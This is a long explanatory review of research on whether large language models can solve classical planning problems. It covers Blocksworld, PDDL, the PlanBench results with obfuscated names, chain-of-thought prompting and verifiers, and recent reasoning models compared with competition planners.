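# Planning failures in large language and multimodal models, and what their written reasoning shows

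## Planning problems, chains of thought and how a plan is checked

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. The field grew out of robotics. Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved between rooms and pushed objects, and wrote a program called STRIPS to plan its actions. Programs in that tradition search through possible actions. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, instead learn to predict how a text continues. In the past few years, researchers have been giving them the same problems and asking for a plan.

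Two disputes have followed. The first is about how well models can plan, and the results have changed quickly. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report a model that outscored specialised planning programs on a set of tasks where GPT-3.5 had solved none. The second is about whether the reasoning that models write out before they answer reflects the computation that produced the answer. Both disputes are hard to understand without an exact idea of what a plan is and what makes one correct.

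### States, actions and goals

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of allowed actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives the example of a person inside a locked house who wants to be outside with the keys. Having the keys is a precondition for unlocking the door, and getting them makes that precondition true. Unlocking the door then makes it possible to leave, so the plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and exit.

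A planning problem is a tuple ⟨F, O, I, G⟩, where F is the set of possible facts, O the set of actions, I the facts true at the start and G the facts that must be true at the end. An action is applicable in a state s if s contains all its preconditions. Applying it adds the facts on its "add list" to s and removes those on its "delete list". A valid plan is a sequence of actions that starts from I and ends in a state containing G, with each action applicable in the state reached before it.

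All this assumes that the planner knows the whole starting state, every action has exactly one outcome, nothing changes unless an action changes it, and time plays no part. Planning under these assumptions is called classical planning, and most tests of language models use it.

Researchers write classical planning problems down in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file holds whatever stays the same from one problem to the next, namely the kinds of fact there can be and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is one action from the domain file for Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a single hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time:

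```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

This means the hand can pick up a block if nothing is on top of it, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand holds the block, and those three conditions are no longer true.

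A classical planner, such as Fast Downward or LAMA, is a program that takes the two files as input and searches for a plan. The simplest method starts from the initial state, lists the applicable actions, tries one, and repeats the process from the resulting state, backing up at dead ends. There can be a huge number of actions to try. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million versions of a single "load" action in a transport problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. Practical planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising states first. A correctly built planner uses only applicable actions, so any plan it returns is valid. A language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid, so they have to be checked.

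### A worked example

Blocksworld has four actions. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put down the block it holds, unstack a block from another block, or stack the block it holds on another. The hand can grasp a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of the block. It can stack a block only on a clear one.

Suppose that C is on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions solve it:

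| Step | Action | Preconditions, all true | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C on A; C clear; hand empty | Holding C; A and B on the table; A and B clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Holding C | A, B and C on the table, all clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B on the table; B clear; hand empty | Holding B; A and C on the table, both clear |
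| 4 | Stack B on C | Holding B; C clear | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A on the table; A clear; hand empty | Holding A; B on C; C on the table; B clear |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Holding A; B clear | A on B; B on C; C on the table; A clear; hand empty |

The last state contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid. A validator is a program that carries out this procedure. It only has to track which facts hold as it goes through the plan once. The usual validator is VAL. Corrêa and colleagues used it to grade models' answers, as did Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) in *Chain of Thoughtlessness*.

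A plausible but mistaken plan is to pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. This builds the tower in the right order, from the bottom up, and the first two actions are valid. The validator stops at the third. Picking up A requires that A is on the table, that the hand is empty and that A is clear. The first two conditions hold, but A is not clear because C is still on it, now with B on top of C.

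A plan can also fail without breaking any rule. Suppose the goal is to have A on B and B on C, and the plan is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A and stack it on B. Every action is allowed and A ends up on B, but B is not on C, and getting it there means taking A off again. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in the 1970s. Planners that finished one part of the goal before starting on the next failed on it.

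### Any plan, or the shortest

The six-action plan is the shortest one, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes one action to grasp the block and one to release it. A plan that first picked B up and put it down again would take eight actions and still be valid. Most studies of language models accept any valid plan, which matters because requiring the shortest one can make an easy problem hard.

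In Blocksworld, finding a plan is much easier than finding the shortest one. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991) describes a simple method for reaching a fully specified goal: move every block that is out of place to the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. The resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest. The paper also proves that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is fast on every large case.

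Finding the shortest plan is hard because blocks can deadlock. Suppose a is above c and d is above e, but the goal is to have a above e and d above c. Neither a nor d can go straight to its place because each is in the other's way, so one of them must first be put on the table, which adds a move. In a large problem, setting aside one well-chosen block may break several deadlocks at once, and the planner must find the smallest set of blocks to set aside. Gupta and Nau give the shortest plan length in moves as p − q + r, where p is the number of blocks, q the number already in their final position and r the number of extra moves. For the earlier three-block example, that is 3 − 0 + 0, or three moves (six actions). The Sussman anomaly adds no difficulty once the planner considers whole stacks rather than one goal fact at a time.

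### Planning and scheduling

In a scheduling problem, the tasks are known from the outset. Each has a duration and needs certain resources, and some must come before others. Solving the problem means assigning times and resources without breaking a constraint. A schedule that does this is feasible, even if a better one exists. In planning, by contrast, the number of actions needed to reach the goal is usually unknown, as Smith, Frank and Jónsson observe in *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*.

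Planning and scheduling are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Smith and colleagues at NASA describe a spacecraft that must choose which observations to make, with which instrument and after which calibration, when every turn towards a new target can take half an hour. What to do and when to do it depend on each other. Qu, Fox and Long (2008), in *JOSH Editorial*, make the same point about the two fields generally. The distinction is still useful for reading the literature on language models. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, note that several benchmarks with "planning" in the title, which ask for a travel itinerary or a meeting time, actually test scheduling.

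Scheduling and planning problems also differ in how hard they can get. Scheduling is NP-hard. A feasible schedule may be very difficult to find, but it is always short and quick to check, since it only has to give each task a time and its resources. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that classical planning in general is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and the complete ones are the hardest in the class. Unlike a schedule, the solution to a planning problem may be too long to write down. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes a page to describe, but its shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

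Bylander's argument shows why modest memory is enough for a plan of that length. To find out whether N steps can lead from one state to another, a program goes through the possible halfway states and checks whether N/2 steps can lead to each one and another N/2 can lead from there to the end state. It splits each of those checks in half in the same way. Even a million steps take only about twenty halvings, so the program never has to store more than a few dozen states at once, although it may run for an extremely long time.

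This result has two limits. First, *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) restates Bylander's theorem and adds that, under a moderate (polynomial) limit on plan length, a proposed plan can be checked by simulating it. Any plan that a language model can write out in full can be checked this way. Second, PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case over all planning problems. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, is that hard in general, but Gupta and Nau's recipe shows that Blocksworld is not, so complexity theory does not explain why a model cannot find any valid Blocksworld plan at all.

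### Reasoning in writing

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. This is one reason to have the model write out intermediate steps. Once it has written down the state after step 3, it can use that state when choosing step 4. The written reasoning steps between the question and the final answer are called a chain of thought, and the chain written for a particular problem is called a trace.

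Chain-of-thought prompting means wording a request so that the model produces such text. The simplest version adds a phrase such as "let's think step by step", without any examples. A more laborious version puts worked examples before the question, in the hope that the model will imitate the procedure as well as the format. One of the prompts that Stechly and colleagues wrote for Blocksworld presents the table above in prose. For every action, it gives the current state, the reason the action is applicable and the resulting state, and it finishes by comparing the final state with the goal. In a response they reprint, GPT-4 follows this pattern line by line for a three-block problem and arrives at a valid six-action plan.

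A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being prompted to, and a longer one when a problem is harder. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model to become widely known. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within weeks, but they had to guess how it worked because OpenAI disclosed little about the design and hid the traces. They suspected that training had rewarded chains of thought that ended in correct answers. They could still observe that its effort varied with the problem. The o1-preview version took 40 seconds on average to solve small Blocksworld problems, and 111 seconds on equivalent problems with random strings for names. Some later models let users inspect the trace, including the Google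 Gemini models that Corrêa and colleagues tested.

A multimodal model takes images, and sometimes video, as well as text. A text prompt can state that C is on A, but a model given a photograph of the blocks has to work that out before it can plan. The faulty four-action plan from earlier would have been valid if all three blocks had started directly on the table. A model that proposes it after seeing a picture may have planned badly, or it may have misread the picture and planned well for the wrong scene, and the validator's report is the same in both cases.

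### Can the model plan, and does its trace show how?

A validator tests whether a model can plan by checking its answers one problem at a time. It can't measure the faithfulness of the model's trace, which is the degree to which the trace reflects what actually determined the answer. The validator receives only a list of actions, and quite different processes can produce the same list.

A model could find the six actions in the worked example by searching, as a classical planner does. It could also move every block to the table and rebuild, a method Corrêa and colleagues often saw in Gemini's Blocksworld traces. Or it could have learned the solution in training, since the Sussman anomaly has been in textbooks for decades. There is only one six-action solution, so all three methods give the same answer, and a model using any of them could write a sensible paragraph about moving blocks to the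 table first.

Checking the trace as well as the plan does not show whether the written reasoning influenced the plan. Every line of GPT-4's response in the example from Stechly and colleagues is correct, but some of those lines may have had no influence on which action came next. They cite earlier work in which models became more likely to answer A to a new question when A was the correct option in all of the prompt's worked examples, but their chains of thought did not reflect this influence.

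A trace can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. If a model writes "A is clear" when C is on top of A, and then tries to pick up A, the plan fails, but the trace may accurately record why.

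## The case that chain-of-thought prompts do not teach models to plan

Since 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has argued that language models do not plan, even when the plans they write are valid. The group argues that a model retrieves text that resembles a plan, and that worked examples in the prompt do not change this because the model imitates the form of an example without learning the procedure behind it. Its experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Reasoning models have since done much better on the same problems.

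### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes what models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, and the result need not match anything in its training text. On this view, a model's answers can be original but can also be wrong for the same reason, and a valid plan is a good guess.

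A correct answer alone doesn't show whether a model retrieved it or reasoned its way to it. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about the first candidates who heard it, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised interview questions. A model trained on much of the web has seen more such questions and answers than any candidate has.

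He grants that models know a great deal about planning. But solving a planning problem takes both knowledge of the available actions and the ability to combine them so that none spoils the conditions another needs. The Sussman anomaly tests this ability. Asking a model for a wedding plan tests only its knowledge, because nobody executes the answer line by line.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a model can't be reasoning in any principled way, because it takes constant time to produce each token, however hard the question. This is a fair point about a model that answers at once, but a model that first writes a thousand tokens of reasoning does far more computation, and it can write more when the problem is harder. The paper responds in a footnote that chain-of-thought prompts and step-by-step training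 change the nature of the original prompt or training. Perhaps they do, but the changed system might still be able to plan, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

The group's main tool is the benchmark from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). A program generates random planning problems in PDDL and turns them into English with fixed templates. After the model answers, the program turns the answer back into PDDL and VAL checks it. Researchers most often use the benchmark's set of 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks. Another domain, Logistics, involves moving packages by truck and aeroplane.

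PlanBench has eight kinds of test, one of which is writing a valid plan, and GPT-4's scores on them were uneven. Given one solved example, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems. It correctly predicted the result of a given sequence of actions in only 31.8% of cases, although that takes no search. In another test, the solved example was the same problem GPT-4 had to solve, with the goal facts in a different order. Copying the plan would have scored 100%, but GPT-4 scored 76.8%. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) offers a reason to expect such unevenness. It analyzes models' answers on eight planning tasks with a kind of statistical analysis common in exam research, and finds evidence for two distinct abilities where others had assumed one.

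People find the same problems fairly easy. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave each of 50 volunteers one Blocksworld problem, and 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan.

To find out whether a model works from the rules or from familiar words, the group used obfuscation. Drew McDermott had introduced the trick at the 1998 planning competition, to check that planning programs relied only on the rules they received. In the version called Mystery Blocksworld, the pick-up action becomes:

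```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (province ?x) (planet ?x) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?x) (not (province ?x))
               (not (planet ?x)) (not (harmony))))
```

In the renamed block-stacking problems, "province" means clear, "planet" means on the table, "harmony" means an empty hand and "pain" means holding a block. Unstacking becomes "feast", and a block on another block "craves" it. The new names don't affect a classical planner, because it never uses the meaning of a name. A model that works from the rules in the prompt should not lose much accuracy either, but one that relies on what it has read about blocks and stacking should lose nearly all of it.

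Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, give results for the leading models from before o1. Each figure is the share of the 600 problems for which the model wrote a valid plan:

| Model | Plain, no example | Plain, one example | Obfuscated, no example | Obfuscated, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 47.3% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 48.1% | 0% | 1.3% |
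| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 57.6% | 0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.1% | 23% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 34.3% | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The best model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none reached 5% on the obfuscated ones. The group also told GPT-4 what each misleading word stood for. With that help it solved 10% of the obfuscated problems, compared with 35% of the plain ones. Models translate well, so a model able to combine translation with its Blocksworld ability should have recovered most of that 35%.

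An earlier result complicates the 5% ceiling. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 an example that spelled out the state before and after every action. On plain Blocksworld this made almost no difference (214 problems solved instead of 206), but on the obfuscated version the number solved rose from 26 to 54, or 9%. That is still poor, but the written steps helped most where the familiar names were gone, which one would not expect if the model could only retrieve memorized plans.

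The obfuscation test shows convincingly that these models depended on familiar names, but it is weaker evidence that they retrieved plans. A model that worked out each plan from what it had learned in text about how hands and blocks behave would also fail once "pick up" became "attack". The misleading words may also have caused some of the failures. When the group replaced them with random strings, GPT-4 did even worse (2% with one example), though random strings are also hard to keep apart. The 50 volunteers worked with ordinary blocks, so there is no human score on the obfuscated test for comparison.

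Further training raises a similar difficulty. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their plans, and it then solved 122 of the 600 test problems. They call the effect limited, but GPT-3 had solved only 6 when given a single example. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, also reports that fine-tuning on optimal plans improves planning, and it investigates prompts with many examples as another route. Kambhampati replies that fine-tuning only turns planning into retrieval from memory. Retrieval could explain almost any improvement on familiar problems, so this view can be tested only on problems that differ from the examples in their names or size.

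### Five prompts, from general to specific

Supporters of chain-of-thought prompting hold that a model can learn a procedure from worked examples in the prompt, without further training. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, Stechly and colleagues tested how far such a procedure generalizes. They used five prompts, each narrower than the last, with GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

The broadest prompt only adds "let's think step by step". The second, called a progression proof, tracks the state before and after each action and could be adapted to any PDDL problem. The third demonstrates Gupta and Nau's table-first method, which works for any Blocksworld problem. The fourth, the stacking prompt, covers only problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The fifth and narrowest covers only those stacking problems in which the tower's blocks are in alphabetical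 order.

Building one tower from blocks on the table takes very little reasoning. The model has to find the one block that the goal doesn't place on another, then stack the rest in the order given in the goal. The examples in the stacking prompt showed towers of two and three blocks, while the test problems had towers of three to twenty.

Stechly and colleagues first tried each prompt on the whole class of problems it was meant for. They found a meaningful gain only for the narrowest classes, and accuracy fell quickly as the number of blocks grew. Then they compared prompts on the same 261 single-tower problems:

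| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| General Blocksworld examples, plans only | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| General Blocksworld procedure | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Single-tower examples, plans only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

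The results don't support their reading that only the most specific prompt keeps anything like GPT-4's improvement from 3.8% to 59.3%. The general procedure took GPT-4 to 51.3%, which is 47 of the 55 percentage points gained with the stacking prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's scores with the two prompts were less than four points apart, and Claude 3 Opus did much better with the general procedure than with the stacking prompt.

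The wording may be part of the explanation. The second half of the general prompt closely matches the stacking prompt, often sentence for sentence. Both say to look at the goal, find the block that can serve as a base, then add the block that goes on top of it. When all the blocks are already on the table, the first half is unnecessary. The models therefore already had the narrow instructions and only needed to skip the rest. One could still call that pattern matching, but of a more flexible kind than the paper describes.

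The progression proof also strongly suggests that what examples say affects more than the style of an answer. Like the general procedure, it contains long, correct reasoning about blocks in arbitrary arrangements. But GPT-4 stayed at 6.9% with the progression proof, which explains why each action is allowed, and reached 51.3% with the general procedure, which explains how to choose the next action.

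The results on tower height are better evidence for the group. With every prompt, accuracy dropped as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. Building a taller tower only means repeating the same step more times, so a model that had learned the procedure and could carry it out reliably would not have this trouble. Stechly and colleagues also tried taking a vote among five sampled answers to each question, but the five plans for most questions were all different, and GPT-4 Turbo's score with the stacking prompt fell from 40.6% to 24.5%. The models seem to have learned something from the prompt, but not a procedure that they could repeat for any number of steps.

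### Coins, letters and sums

Blocksworld could be an unusual case, so Stechly and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on three tasks like those in earlier work on chains of thought, in versions that can be made arbitrarily long. In the coin-flip task, a series of people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model says whether the coin is still heads up. In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a list. In the arithmetic task, the model simplifies expressions with nested brackets, such as 3/(9−(5+1)), in which every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9.

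| Prompt | Coin flip | Last letters | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 56.4% | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7% | 52.5% | 56.1% |
| Worked examples | 98.9% | 51.1% | 50.4% |
| Incorrect worked examples | 96.8% | 48.2% | not tested |

Coin flipping was the only task where performance held up well on longer problems. With worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo was perfect up to four steps and first fell below 90% at 31 steps. The task requires little more than counting, and guessing would score 50%. On the other two tasks, the benefit of the examples faded as problems grew, as it had in Blocksworld. In long last-letter problems, the answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the prompt changed the form of the answers without teaching a method. But a model that followed the method and lost its place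 in the list would make the same mistakes.

The incorrect examples are more telling. If models learned the method from the examples, faulty examples should have done real harm, yet they cost only two or three points. The simple instruction to think step by step did about as well as the worked examples, too. For these tasks, it looks as though the model already knew what to do and only needed a reason to write it out. (Later experiments pursued the same idea in training, with traces swapped between problems.)

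This doesn't apply as clearly to Blocksworld, where "let's think step by step" raised GPT-4's score by about one point and the general procedure raised it by 47. Stechly and colleagues did not report results for a Blocksworld prompt with a faulty procedure, which would have shown whether the gain came from the correct content of the examples.

Stechly and colleagues tested one rival explanation for the failures on long problems, which is that small errors at each step accumulate. A model with 98% accuracy per step would get only about 55% of 30-step chains right. The arithmetic task makes this explanation easy to check because only 118 single steps are possible (36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions). All five models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and the small Llama 3 8B, scored 100% on these steps. The researchers conclude that accumulating error can't be the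 cause, and that the models had failed to learn the algorithm.

The check rules out mistakes in individual calculations, but each step in a long chain also requires the model to find the innermost bracket and copy the rest of the expression with the result in the right place. Asking for 8/1 on its own doesn't test either of these, so small copying errors could still add up over 29 operations.

### Letting a verifier decide

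If a model's plans are guesses, many researchers expected that letting it check them would help, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Kambhampati replies that this argument applies to programs that actually solve the problem. If a model also produces its verdicts by retrieval, there is no reason to expect it to be better at checking than at planning.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on plain and obfuscated Blocksworld and two other puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, a sound verifier (a program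 that never misjudges an answer) checked the answers instead. In the last column below, GPT-4 received the original question up to 25 times, without feedback, until the verifier found a correct answer.

| Problem | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier reports first error | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
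| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

In graph colouring, self-checking made the results much worse because GPT-4 rejected almost everything. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. A model that does this discards its correct answers and continues until the rounds run out. GPT-4 was a better judge on plain Blocksworld, where it rejected 24 of 155 valid plans and accepted 64 of 345 invalid ones. Self-checking there raised its score from 40% to 55%.

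GPT-4 did improve on plain Blocksworld, which is the most direct test among the four of the claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that models "cannot verify plans and thus cannot improve by self-critiquing". The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that GPT-4 judged plans unreliably and that a real verifier did better in every case.

Stechly and colleagues also argue that the content of the feedback hardly matters, since repeated fresh attempts did about as well. This is right for three of the four problems, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 reached 60% when the verifier's feedback was only that the plan was wrong and 87% when the feedback identified the first faulty action. GPT-4 could evidently make some use of an explanation when the problem was about ordinary blocks.

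The group's proposed remedy, LLM-Modulo, builds on these results. The model proposes a plan and a set of external critics checks it. For a PDDL problem, the main critic can be VAL. Other critics might check a budget or a timetable, and a language model may serve as a critic for matters of style, which have no strict standard of correctness. A controller gathers the objections into a new prompt, and the loop continues until every critic that enforces a hard constraint accepts the plan. People help write the formal rules and clarify the problem, but they don't take part in the loop, because a person who knows the answer might steer the model towards it with hints and then credit the model with the result.

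In an early version from 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 VAL's error messages on 50 Blocksworld problems it had failed. GPT-4 solved 41 of them (82%) within 15 rounds, needing fewer than four on average. It also solved 35 of 50 failed Logistics problems. Its faulty plans also helped LPG, a planner that repairs draft plans. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plans, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one.

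The arrangement is unnecessary for Blocksworld, because Fast Downward solves all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner is far more efficient wherever one applies. They intend the arrangement for problems that nobody has fully written down in PDDL, such as planning a trip from a request in ordinary English. On a travel benchmark where the best earlier methods reached only 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they report a roughly sixfold improvement within ten rounds, though the resulting score is still only a few per cent.

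LLM-Modulo guarantees that a plan which passes its critics is correct according to their rules, but not that the model will ever propose such a plan. On obfuscated Blocksworld, VAL's error messages helped GPT-4 solve only 5 of 50 failed problems, because GPT-4 rarely came up with a plausible plan for VAL to correct.

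## The case that reasoning models can now plan

Until September 2024, no model had solved more than 62.6% of PlanBench's 600 small Blocksworld problems. Within a week of o1-preview's release that month, Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the same problems, and it solved 97.8%. It also solved 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading words for names and on which no earlier model had reached 5%. Those words had been public for two years and might have been in the training data, so the group made a new version with random strings for names. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems. The group's longer paper on o1 reports similar results for Logistics, with 94% of problems solved under ordinary names and 52% when the names were obfuscated.

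Because of these results, the group wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", though they still regarded earlier models as approximate retrievers.

The model o1-preview struggled with longer problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions each, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. The early version tested seemed to have a limit on how much reasoning it could write per problem, which may have lowered this score.

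Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, added DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. *LLMs and Planning*, the group's code repository, lists its scores beside those of o1-preview:

| Problems | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Same problems, misleading words | 52.8% | 43.3% |
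| Same problems, random strings | 37.3% | 25.8% |
| Blocksworld, at least 20 actions | 23.6% | 53.6% |

DeepSeek R1 relied more on familiar names than o1-preview did, yet it solved more than twice as many of the long problems. Relying on familiar names and struggling with long problems therefore seem to be separate weaknesses.

### Models against competition planners

The best models scored near 100% on the small Blocksworld problems, so these problems could no longer separate them from each other or from a classical planner. For a harder test, Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which researchers' planning programs compete. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, so that no model could have seen the 360 tasks in training. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's. The biggest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some tasks need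 plans of more than 1,000 actions.

Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write a search program and run it. The prompt contained the domain and task files in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. The planners used for comparison were LAMA, a common choice in earlier studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners from the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, on one processor core.

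The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. The obfuscated tasks use random strings. Obfuscation makes no difference to a planner, so Scorpion Maidu has only one column.

| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
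| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images, and send back data | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
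| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total (of 360) | | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, and GPT-5 matched LAMA, which solved 204. GPT-5 also wrote a valid plan of 1,729 actions for a Miconic task.

OpenAI's models improved abruptly. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random strings. GPT-5, released four months later, solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with random strings. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning. Models have also sustained long reasoning outside formal planning. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture.

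Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to mean much, because each model had only one attempt and the scores depend a good deal on chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved 31 Spanner tasks with ordinary names and 41 with random strings, although there is no obvious reason why random strings would make a task easier.

The lead also comes entirely from two domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, and 25 fewer in the other six. The planners are well ahead in Sokoban and in Miconic, where all three solved every task. In Rovers, LAMA solved 34 tasks, more than twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The planners also have different strengths, and running all three on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks, the sum of the best planner score in each domain.

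Despite these caveats, the older claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds. A model that writes valid plans for two thirds of a set of competition-sized tasks, on its first attempt and without tools, can plan in the sense that PlanBench was built to test.

### Names, and whether the models saw through them

Obfuscation still lowers scores. DeepSeek R1 fell from 157 solved tasks to 93, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 245 to 231. Chiari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, take such drops as confirmation that recent progress comes from world knowledge rather than symbolic search. World knowledge might explain much of DeepSeek R1's performance, since it lost 41% of its tasks, but it is a poor explanation of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which fell by less than 6%. Even GPT-5 solved 152 tasks with meaningless names, where knowledge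 about sandwiches or lifts could help only if the model had worked out what the names stood for.

Corrêa and colleagues looked through Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. A grid in which something pushes boxes is recognisably Sokoban whatever the boxes are called. In these domains the model could have fallen back on methods it had read about. Corrêa and colleagues reply that the model never identified the other four domains, where obfuscation reduced the number of tasks it solved by only seven, from 141 to 134. Their table also shows a drop of seven in the four domains it did identify, from 104 to 97, so recognising the domain did not make the obfuscation less harmful.

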